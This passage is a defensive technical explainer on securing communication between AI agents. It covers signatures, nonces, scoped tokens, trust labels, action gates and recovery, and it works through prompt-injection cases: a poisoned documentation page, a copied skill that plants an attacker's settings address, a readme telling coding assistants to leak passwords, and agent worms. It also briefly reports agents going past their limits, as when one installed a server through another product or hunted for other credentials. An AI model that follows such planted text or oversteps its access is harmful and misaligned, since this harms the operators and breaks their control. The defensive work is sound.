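A signature helps when a card passes through several systems before an agent reads it, because the signature stays with the card. TLS authenticates one connection, while a card's signature remains valid after the card has been stored or sent through a registry, according to *Card signing* in the documentation for AG2, a toolkit for building agents.

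The same card can be written in different ways, for example with its fields in another order, so the publisher first converts it to a standard form, leaves out the signature field, and signs the result with a private key. The client repeats the conversion and checks the signature against the publisher's public key. If a web address in the card had been changed, the check would fail.

A2A makes signing optional. A client that checks signatures needs a reliable source for the public key. The signature's header can include an address where the client can fetch the key, but a client that trusts any such address gains little, because an impostor could sign a fake card with its own key and include that key's address. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore recommends a policy that states which signers to accept and what to do when a key is revoked.

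A card with a valid signature can still contain unsafe text, because a genuine publisher can exaggerate an agent's skills or put an instruction in the skill descriptions. The harness can avoid some of this risk by reading the address and login requirements with ordinary code and treating the descriptions as untrusted text.

### Signed messages with nonces and fixed fields

If a message passes through a queue, the sender can sign the message itself. A nonce, a random value that the sender uses only once, lets the receiver detect a second copy. The deployment request might contain these fields:

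| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender and recipient | Coding agent, deployment agent |
| Action | Deploy |
| Build | Hash of the version that passed its tests |
| Target | Test server |
| Settings address | The company's settings service |
| Nonce | A new random value |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after sending |

The coding agent's harness signs all of these fields. It keeps the private key out of the model's prompt, so hostile text can't persuade the model to reveal it. The deployment agent's harness accepts the message only if

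signature is valid AND recipient is correct AND time ≤ expiry AND nonce is new

The harness then stores the nonce until the message expires. After that, it can delete the nonce because it would reject any copy of the message as expired, so the list of stored nonces stays short. Including the recipient in the signed text prevents an attacker from reusing the request with another agent.

The harness also has to allow for legitimate repeats. If a connection fails before the reply arrives, the coding agent may not know whether the deployment happened. When it sends the request again with the same nonce, the receiver should return the earlier result without deploying a second time. MCP makes this slightly harder because its July revision requires a client to repeat a lost request under a new request ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server can't recognise the repeat from that ID, so the nonce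 has to be one of the tool's arguments.

A2A leaves message signatures to developers. It handles identity through the connection and its credentials, not in the message. Each message has an identifier, which a receiver could use to detect repeats. An agent may send the same notification about a task more than once, so receivers have to expect repeated notifications.

A schema limits a message to fixed fields. The readme in the first section contained an instruction for coding assistants to include the project's passwords in any deployment request. The schema for this request has no password field, so the harness would reject a message that included one. A2A can carry structured data, but it recommends that programs ignore fields they don't recognise, so that older programs can work with newer ones. A company that wants to reject unknown fields has to check for them in its own data format.

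If every field in a message has a fixed meaning, a conventional program can carry out the request without a language model, which avoids most prompt injection at the receiving end. However, the deployment agent can then handle only requests that somebody anticipated, and adding even one free-text field for a model to read, such as "notes", would make prompt injection possible again.

### Tokens with fewer rights at each hop

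The deployment agent can access the test server no matter who asks it to. To avoid acting as a confused deputy, it needs to check what the sender has permission to request. The sender can provide this information by including a token with its request. A token is a piece of data from an authorization server, a service that issues and limits permissions.

When one agent passes work to another, it can get a new token for that agent with fewer rights:

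rights(new token) ⊆ rights(old token)

The receiving agent then uses only the rights that it and the token have in common.

| Who | Rights for this task |
|---|---|
| Developer | Edit all code and deploy any service to the test or live server |
| Coding agent | Edit the billing code and deploy the billing service to the test server |
| Deployment agent, for this request | Deploy one particular build to the test server in the next ten minutes |

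Even if hostile text led the deployment agent to try to update the live server, the token wouldn't authorise the update. A check outside the model has to enforce the token's limits, since the agent still holds its own credentials. In Zha and Wang's experiment, such a check could have stopped the privileged agent, provided the first agent's token didn't include the right to run commands.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, but a tool server may have another agent behind it, so MCP's rules also matter for messages between agents. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) uses OAuth 2.1, a common standard for access tokens. A client must name the server it wants a token for. That server must reject tokens meant for any other server and must not pass on the tokens it receives. Without these rules, a malicious server could use a client's token elsewhere. The protection depends partly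 on the authorization server because, according to *Authorization*, some authorization servers cannot tie a token to a particular server.

MCP doesn't require a token's rights to shrink as work moves along a chain, and a single agent's rights can even grow. If a tool needs a right that the agent's token lacks, the server can specify the missing right, and the client should request a new token with the old rights and the new one. This avoids repeated logins, but an agent on a long task may collect many rights, and a poisoned page could influence which ones it requests. The authorization server or the user can still refuse.

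A2A leaves permission rules to each agent's operator, but it provides a procedure for an agent that lacks permission partway through a task. The agent pauses the task and explains what it needs, and the agent that gave it the task can approve, refuse or pass the question up the chain. Ghumare notes that pausing grants no permission by itself, and that an approval for one step doesn't cover later messages on the same task. A2A Protocol recommends delivering any credential directly to the agent that needs it. If the credential travels back along the chain instead, every agent on the way can read it unless it is encrypted.

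A February 2026 draft on the IETF's website covers both delegation and replay protection for A2A, so developers may eventually have a standard way to combine them. The draft is a proposal by individual authors and has not been adopted as an internet standard.

### Trust labels on messages

The trust labels described earlier lose their value if they disappear when one agent writes to another. The coding agent's harness can prevent this by attaching a label to each field in the message. It might label the build's target "trusted" because the developer chose it, and a settings address "untrusted" because it came from a web page. The harness should sign the labels along with the rest of the message, since an attacker could otherwise change them.

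The receiver has to trust the sender's harness to label the fields correctly. This is reasonable inside one company, where both agents may use the same software, but riskier with an outside agent, which could label everything as trusted. The receiving harness can instead lower the trust label on anything from outside, whatever label the sender gave it.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari tested a simpler label that marks each message as coming from another agent, so that the receiving model doesn't mistake it for the user's. They report that the label greatly reduced the spread of the attack when combined with other safeguards. But the model reads this label as text and may ignore it. A label that an action gate checks would still apply even if the model had accepted the hostile text.

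### Limits on who may message whom

A company can also list which agents may contact each other and block all other messages. In *Making agent to agent A2A communication secure and reliable with Dapr*, Diagrid, which sells software for this purpose, describes one way to enforce such a list. A small program next to each agent identifies the caller through mutual TLS and checks the list before the request reaches the agent.

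These limits matter most against worms. A worm can keep spreading if each infected agent infects more than one other on average:

new infections per agent = agents that read its messages × chance that each becomes infected

If ten agents share a channel, each agent's messages reach nine others, and a worm spreads when each recipient's chance of infection is above one in nine. If each agent may contact only the next one in a line, an infected agent can infect at most one other. If the deployment agent may reply to the coding agent but not start conversations, it can't pass the worm to any new agent.

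Limits on message routes can't stop hostile text on a permitted route, such as the one the coding agent needs to contact the deployment agent. The limits also have to cover shared services, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident used a package server to post messages to each other.

### What A2A and MCP require

| Subject | A2A | MCP, July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the caller | Required for every request, by a method that the receiver's card names | Optional; where a remote server uses it, every request needs a token |
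| Identifying the receiver | Recommended, through its TLS certificate | The client must name the intended server when it asks for a token |
| Deciding what the caller may do | A check on every operation is required, but operators write the rules | The server must reject tokens for other servers; asking for few rights is recommended |
| Passing on credentials | Possible by agreement; tying them to one agent is recommended | Servers must not pass on the tokens they receive |
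| Signed descriptions of agents | Optional | Not applicable, since MCP describes tools |

MCP's rules on tokens apply to remote servers. A local server that the harness starts on the same machine should take its credentials from its environment. The July revision also tightened the login process. A client must now keep each authorization server's credentials separate and must not use them with another authorization server. If a reply names the authorization server that sent it, the client must check that this is the server it contacted. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, says that clients need to check these relationships explicitly.

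### One deployment request, three times

Suppose the company uses all of these defences, and its agents communicate through a message queue. An attacker can add messages to the queue but doesn't have the coding agent's private key.

In the first attack, the attacker writes a request to deploy a malicious build and names the coding agent as the sender. The deployment agent's harness checks the signature with the coding agent's public key. The check fails, and the harness discards the request before the model sees it.

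In the second case, the attacker copies a genuine request from an old log and puts it back in the queue. The request is for a version of the billing service that the company has since replaced because of a security flaw. The signature is valid because the coding agent wrote the message, but the message expired weeks ago, so the harness rejects it. If the attacker had resent it within ten minutes, the harness would have rejected it because its nonce had already been used.

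In the third, the attacker doesn't touch the queue but adds a claim to the PDF library's documentation page that the service must load its settings from a certain address. The coding agent reads the page while adding the library, accepts the claim and puts the address in its deployment request, and its harness signs the message.

| Check | Forged request | Replayed request | Request based on a poisoned page |
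|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Refused | Passes | Passes |
| Recipient, expiry and nonce | Not reached | Refused | Passes |
| Fixed fields | Not reached | Not reached | Passes |
| Rights in the token | Not reached | Not reached | Passes |
| Trust label on the settings address | Not reached | Not reached | Refused |

Authentication can't stop the third request. It checks that the coding agent sent the message, that nobody has changed it, and that it is new, and all three are true. The false information entered before the harness signed the message, so a stronger signature wouldn't help.

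The label stops the request because the address came from an outside page, and the deployment agent's policy requires a trusted one. The harness can then ask the developer to approve it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that approval screens may show only the first agent's general aim and hide what the other agents will do. A question like "Deploy the invoice feature?" would leave out the address and the page it came from, which the developer needs to see.

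A stricter schema would also work in this case, either by accepting only addresses from a company list or by omitting the address field so that the deployment agent uses its own settings. But the coding agent could instead write the attacker's address into the billing code. The request would then contain only the hash of a build that had passed its tests, so the schema would have no suspicious address to reject.

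A cautious harness would label that whole build untrusted, because the agent read outside pages while writing it. Agents write most of their code this way, so a gate that refused every untrusted build would block most deployments. The company could let a person clear the label after reviewing the changes, or accept untrusted builds on a test server that holds no real data and can't contact outside addresses.

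### How much do these defences help?

The A2A and MCP specifications include no measurements of how their rules affect attacks or task completion. The closest test of signatures is probably the one by Fei and colleagues described in the previous section, but it verified a user's messages to one agent, not messages between agents.

Zha and Wang measured the effect of removing permissions in one of their three frameworks.

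| Permissions removed | Did the worm stay in the agent's files? | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Sending messages | Yes | No |
| Writing files | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

Removing both stopped the worm but also prevented the agent from doing its normal work. Zha and Wang argue that permissions are too crude because each step of the attack is something the agent may legitimately do. The danger lies in the order of the steps:

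hostile text goes into a file → the model reads the file → the agent takes a risky action

The RTW-A defence interrupts this sequence in four places. It stops the agent from changing its main instruction files while it runs. It marks files that contain outside text, or that the agent wrote after reading such text, and keeps them out of the prompt while the agent can take risky actions. It accepts new memories only in fixed formats. Once the agent has read outside text, RTW-A blocks risky actions until something other than the model clears the restriction.

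Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules. The proof assumes that the harness checks every route a file can take to the model and marks everything the agent writes after reading hostile text. In their test on one framework, RTW-A blocked every attack they had demonstrated.

They also state that it didn't disrupt legitimate work, but they report no task completion rates and have not yet published the delay it adds. The claim is hard to reconcile with their definitions, which count running commands and sending messages to other agents as risky actions. Taken literally, these definitions would stop the coding agent from running its tests or contacting the deployment agent after it opened the PDF library's documentation. A company would have to work out who or what may lift the restriction, and how often ordinary tasks would wait for that to happen.

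## How do the controls fit together, and what do they cost?

A company that uses controls from every previous section can stop the same attack at several points. But some of these controls rely on the same information, so a single mistake can disable several of them.

### One attack, from a skill to the test server

An attacker copies a popular skill for laying out invoices and publishes the copy under a similar name. The developer approves the copy while it is harmless. The attacker then adds an example configuration in which the billing service loads its settings from the attacker's server. During its next task, the invoice agent reads the example and saves a note that the service gets its settings from that server. A week later, the agent uses the note in a deployment request.

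| Stage | Control that could stop the attack | What gets through if the control fails |
|---|---|---|
| The harness loads the changed skill | A digest of the approved files, which no longer matches | The example enters the model's prompt |
| The agent saves the note | An untrusted label on the note, because its content came from the skill | A note that looks like the agent's own experience and remains after someone removes the skill |
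| The agent writes the deployment request | A label on the settings address, or a schema that accepts only the company's addresses | A correctly signed request with the attacker's address in it |
| The deployment agent calls its deployment tool | An action gate that requires a trusted settings address | A billing service with the attacker's settings |
| The service starts on the test server | Egress control on that server | A connection to the attacker, who can change how the service behaves |

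A sandbox would stop a script in the skill from stealing passwords, but this attack doesn't need a script. The digest wouldn't help if the first version had been malicious or if the skill had only linked to an outside page.

The label on the note, the label in the request and the action gate all depend on how the harness labels the skill. If the harness labels it trusted because the developer approved it, the note and the request get the same label, and the gate allows the call. Suppose each of these three controls misses one attack in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attacks, but if every miss comes from the same wrong label, all three miss the same 20%. The schema and the egress control don't use the label, so they add more protection than another check that does.

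*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) follows an agent's work through eight stages, including log storage, which is easy to forget. An attacker's text can end up in a log and mislead whoever investigates the attack. An agent may also read the log later and treat the deployment as a successful precedent. The paper is an untested design proposal.

### How much do existing defences cover?

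Few defences cover more than one or two of these stages. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers and compares 12 defences, including CaMeL, Fides and Progent, on ten properties. The counts below include partial coverage.

| Property | Defences that have it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Checks on tool use | 11 |
| Separation of untrusted input | 6 |
| Detailed policies | 6 |
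| Records for an audit | 4 |
| Compatibility with existing systems | 4 |
| Limits on running code | 2 |
| Practical deployment | 2 |
| Recovery after an attack | 2 |
| Proof of where components came from | 1 |
| Protection of memory | 0 |

Three of the 11 defences that check tool use do so only partly. One person classified all the papers, so another reader might have counted differently.

The zero for memory depends on which 12 defences Chen and colleagues chose. A-MemGuard, which compares an agent's memories with each other, dates from 2025 but isn't among them. They also cite another paper that proposes authenticated writes and origin checks for memory. But they are right that most work had focused on the moment when an agent calls a tool.

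Newer research systems have largely filled this gap. MemLineage (which appeared two months after the survey), TMA-NM and PPMF all track where memories come from and check this before the agent acts. RTW-A protects an agent's files as well as its tool calls. But these systems have had little testing outside the groups that built them. None of them verifies packages or isolates code, so a company would have to combine them with other controls.

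Recovery remains a larger gap. Chen and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found none that measured how long recovery takes or whether revoking a permission works. Nobody has tested a clean-up based on MemLineage's records either.

### Installing several controls together

Even if suitable controls exist, each developer has to install and configure them. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, built a harness called SHarD that installs three controls with a single command. It extends Pi, an open-source harness, and divides the work as follows:

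- SandyClaw, an outside scanning service, examines a skill before the model reads it. SHarD sends the service only the skill's web address.
- nono, a sandboxing program, has the operating system's kernel limit file and network access. If SHarD starts outside the sandbox, it restarts itself inside.
- An extension compares each shell command with a list of forbidden patterns. The demonstration version blocks two commands that delete files and folders.

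Gore ran 23 tests on SHarD, on Pi without the controls, and on Claude Code and Codex with and without similar controls. A pass scored one point and a partial failure half a point. Each cell gives the score without the controls, then the score with them.

| Tests | Claude Code | Codex | Pi and SHarD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill scanning | 58.3% → 100% | 16.7% → 75.0% | 58.3% → 100% |
| Forbidden commands | 50.0% → 100% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 50.0% → 100% |
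| Sandbox | 58.3% → 100% | 50.0% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 100% |
| Hostile content | 66.7% → 66.7% | 61.1% → 61.1% | 37.5% → 44.4% |
| All tests | 60.9% → 87.0% | 45.7% → 69.6% | 52.3% → 78.3% |

Each test checked a simple function, such as whether the sandbox blocked access to a forbidden folder, so these scores show that the controls work at a basic level but not how they would perform against a determined attacker.

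The controls also interfered with each other. Gore first included a filter for hostile content, but it flagged the skill scanner as a prompt injection, which stopped the scan. The filter also reacted in only one of the nine tests designed for it, so Gore left it out of SHarD. On Codex, nono's network filter clashed with Codex's own proxy, and Gore couldn't get the filter to work.

A sandbox is useful even when another control should handle the problem. In one test, Gore asked the unprotected Pi agent to install a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support MCP, so the agent searched the disk, found Claude Code and installed the server there instead. A sandbox that hid Claude Code's folder would have prevented this. The list of forbidden commands is weaker than a sandbox because an agent can delete a file without using any command on the list.

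Claude Code, one of the products in Gore's study, saves notes between sessions, so memory poisoning is a risk for it. Gore excluded that risk on the grounds that a coding agent on one machine has no long-term memory store, and also excluded messages between agents. SHarD would therefore help at the start of the attack on the billing service but not with the note or the deployment request.

### Flaws in the harness itself

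The harness loads skills, labels memories and checks permissions, so a flaw in its code can defeat a control whose rules are correct. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, along with the flawed code. The advisories list 12 of the flaws as critical and 134 as high severity. The most common kind, with 77 cases, let someone bypass an authorisation check. In another case, the harness copied the name of a project folder into the system prompt, so whoever named the folder could write text that the model would read as the designer's instructions.

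The count covers only one product over about three and a half months. It doesn't show that OpenClaw is less secure than other harnesses, since a popular open-source project may attract more people who look for flaws.

Ordinary code scanners missed most of the problems. Zhang and colleagues wrote additional rules using 229 advisories published before April 2026, then tested the rules on 217 later advisories.

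| Scanner | Later flaws found with standard rules | With the additional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The standard rules look for mistakes common in web applications, but a harness has unusual parts such as a skill loader and a memory writer. The test was generous, however, because it counted a flaw as found if there was any alert in a file that the developers later changed to fix it.

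The additional rules also produced many false alarms. On OpenClaw's current code, each scanner raised more than 3,400 alerts. Zhang and colleagues checked 25 from each scanner, and only three in each sample matched the flaw the rule described. At that rate, a developer would have to read about eight alerts to find one worth investigating.

A harness usually runs as one program with the user's full access, so a flaw in its skill loader may also let an attacker change its permission checks. Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's own process the weakest kind for this reason. A company can run the action gate as a separate program and give it the only copy of the deployment credential. A compromised harness could still request a deployment, but it couldn't carry one out without the gate. It could also report a false origin for a value, so the gate would need its own record of origins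 to detect this.

### Logs, alerts and stop switches

If every control fails, the company has to detect the attack from its records. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads a hostile GitHub issue, opens a file of cloud credentials and sends them to an outside address. A simple log would show a series of normal-looking tool calls. A more useful log would also record which earlier results each call used, so an investigator could connect the issue, the credentials and the outgoing request. The same information could trigger an alert when the deployment request uses an address from a skill.

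Agents need their own identities, because if an agent uses the developer's account, nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. Oswal and Cadeddu also warn that an agent may keep retrying an action after a refusal and fill the log with identical entries. For actions that no policy covers yet, they keep one entry per type of action and update it at each attempt. They store the names of the arguments but not their values, because an unfamiliar action might contain a password.

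An attacker or an employee may try to alter the log. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, each entry includes a hash that ties it to earlier entries and is signed with a key kept outside the database. Customers can export the log and check it with an independent tool. Someone who controls both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the whole log, but comparing it with an older exported copy would reveal the change.

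Their system also has a stop switch, which the gate checks before every action. Using it is faster than waiting for the agent's credentials to expire, which takes minutes. But the switch takes effect only at the next action, so the company also has to end any command already running in the sandbox.

An order to stop may not reach every part of the system. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an individual's draft and not an internet standard, covers orders that pass through several programs, any of which may reject them or fail to carry them out. The company should therefore wait for each program to confirm that it has stopped.

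Detection can take much longer than stopping, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's July incident.

### Recovering from the attack

If the developer discovers the attacker's address on the test server, the company could recover as follows:

1. Stop both agents, their running commands and the billing service, and hold any messages still in the queue.
2. Copy the logs and memories to storage that the agents can't change.
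3. Revoke every token and credential that the agents or the service could read, and issue new ones.
4. Remove the skill, the note and everything based on the note, using the records of origin described earlier.
5. Rebuild the test server from a clean copy and deploy a version of the code that someone has checked.
6. Close the original route, for instance by requiring a new approval whenever a skill changes, and only then restart the agents.

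The agents have to stop before the company revokes their credentials, because an agent that is still running might look for other credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The last step is just as important, because rebuilding OpenAI's package server kept its agents off the internet only briefly.

### Measured costs

Each control takes time, blocks some useful work or needs someone's attention. The table collects some of the clearest measurements from this section and earlier ones.

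| Control | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Scanning a skill before use, in Gore's tests | 1 minute 49 seconds to 8 minutes 13 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds without the scan |
| SEAgent's fixed rules | About 3 to 6 milliseconds per check |
| RobustRAG's voting | 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer |
| CaMeL's action gate, with DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Completed tasks fell from 89.5% to 38.6% |
| PPMF's memory checks, with a fifth of the origins missing | 19% of legitimate actions refused |
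| Scanning OpenClaw's code with the additional rules | About eight alerts to read for each one worth investigating |

None of these studies measured the financial cost. The main expenses would probably be extra calls to language models, additional programs to run and staff time. Oswal and Cadeddu's system, for example, needs a helper program beside every agent and adds a delay to each request. If the gate breaks down, it blocks every request, which stops all the agents that depend on it.

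The figures also can't be added up, because they come from different models and tasks. But even rare false alarms can become a problem when an agent takes many steps. If a control wrongly stops a share f of legitimate steps, and its mistakes are unrelated, the share of tasks with n steps that finish without interruption is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a control raised a false alarm on 1% of steps, only 74% of 30-step tasks would finish without interruption. With two such controls, the share would fall to 55%. A company that ran 1,000 of these tasks a day with one control would have about 260 interrupted. A person who spent a minute on each would need more than four hours a day, and a minute may not be enough to check where a settings address came from.

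Companies can reduce this burden by reserving the strictest checks for actions that are hard to undo. For instance, the invoice agent could edit code freely in its sandbox but need a trusted address for any deployment. Sandboxes can also make permission prompts less frequent, so they take up less of people's attention.

### The Agent Control Standard

A company that wants to add its own checks often has to do so differently for each harness. The Agent Control Standard, launched in May 2026, is meant to give harnesses a common way to connect to outside controls. Staff at the security company Zenity coordinated the work. On 2 September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

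The harness pauses at certain points, called hooks, and sends a description of the next action to a separate program, the "Guardian Agent". There are hooks for receiving input, calling a tool, running code, saving a memory and starting another agent. The Guardian Agent can allow, refuse or change the action. According to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), it can also ask about the action or defer it. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which helped found the project.

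In the attack on the billing service, the Guardian Agent could use the memory hook to examine the note before the agent saved it, and the tool hook to examine the deployment. The standard also covers logs in formats that security teams already use and a bill of materials that the harness updates as the agent loads new components.

The standard provides places to enforce a policy, but the company still has to write the policy. If the Guardian Agent uses a language model, hostile text may mislead or stall it, just as it may any other model-based guard. Fogel explains that only a small core of the standard is mandatory and that tracking where data came from is optional. A harness could therefore follow the standard and still have no record that the settings address came from a skill.

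The first version of the Agent Control Standard is a preview. A copy of its code repository, which may be out of date, lists working examples as a goal for the next version and changes to A2A and MCP as a later goal.

A more basic limit, according to *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (Montenegro, 2026), is that people usually authorise a goal, not each action, and a control can't recover a decision that nobody recorded. The developer asked for a deployment but never decided where the service should get its settings. The Guardian Agent could ask the developer, but couldn't work out the answer from the request.

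Microsoft has a separate project with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification. Microsoft describes the project's main part as a portable file that sets out where, when and how to enforce policies. A product advertised as supporting "ACS" could support either one.

### Legal requirements and official advice

OWASP's standard is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is law. IETF's *Agent Audit Trail*, another draft by an individual, quotes Article 12 of the Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The draft says that the Act applies in full from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The invoice agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an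 agent that screens job applicants could.

National cyber agencies have so far offered advice. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, announced joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. TechInformed reports that the agencies advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding an agent's autonomy later. The invoice agent, for example, could start with made-up invoices on a test server without customer data.

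The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Forkast reports is separate from OWASP's work and not formally coordinated with it. NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. According to the Agent Control Standard's launch announcement, the framework calls for continuous monitoring and a way to switch off systems that go outside acceptable limits, but leaves the technical details to others.
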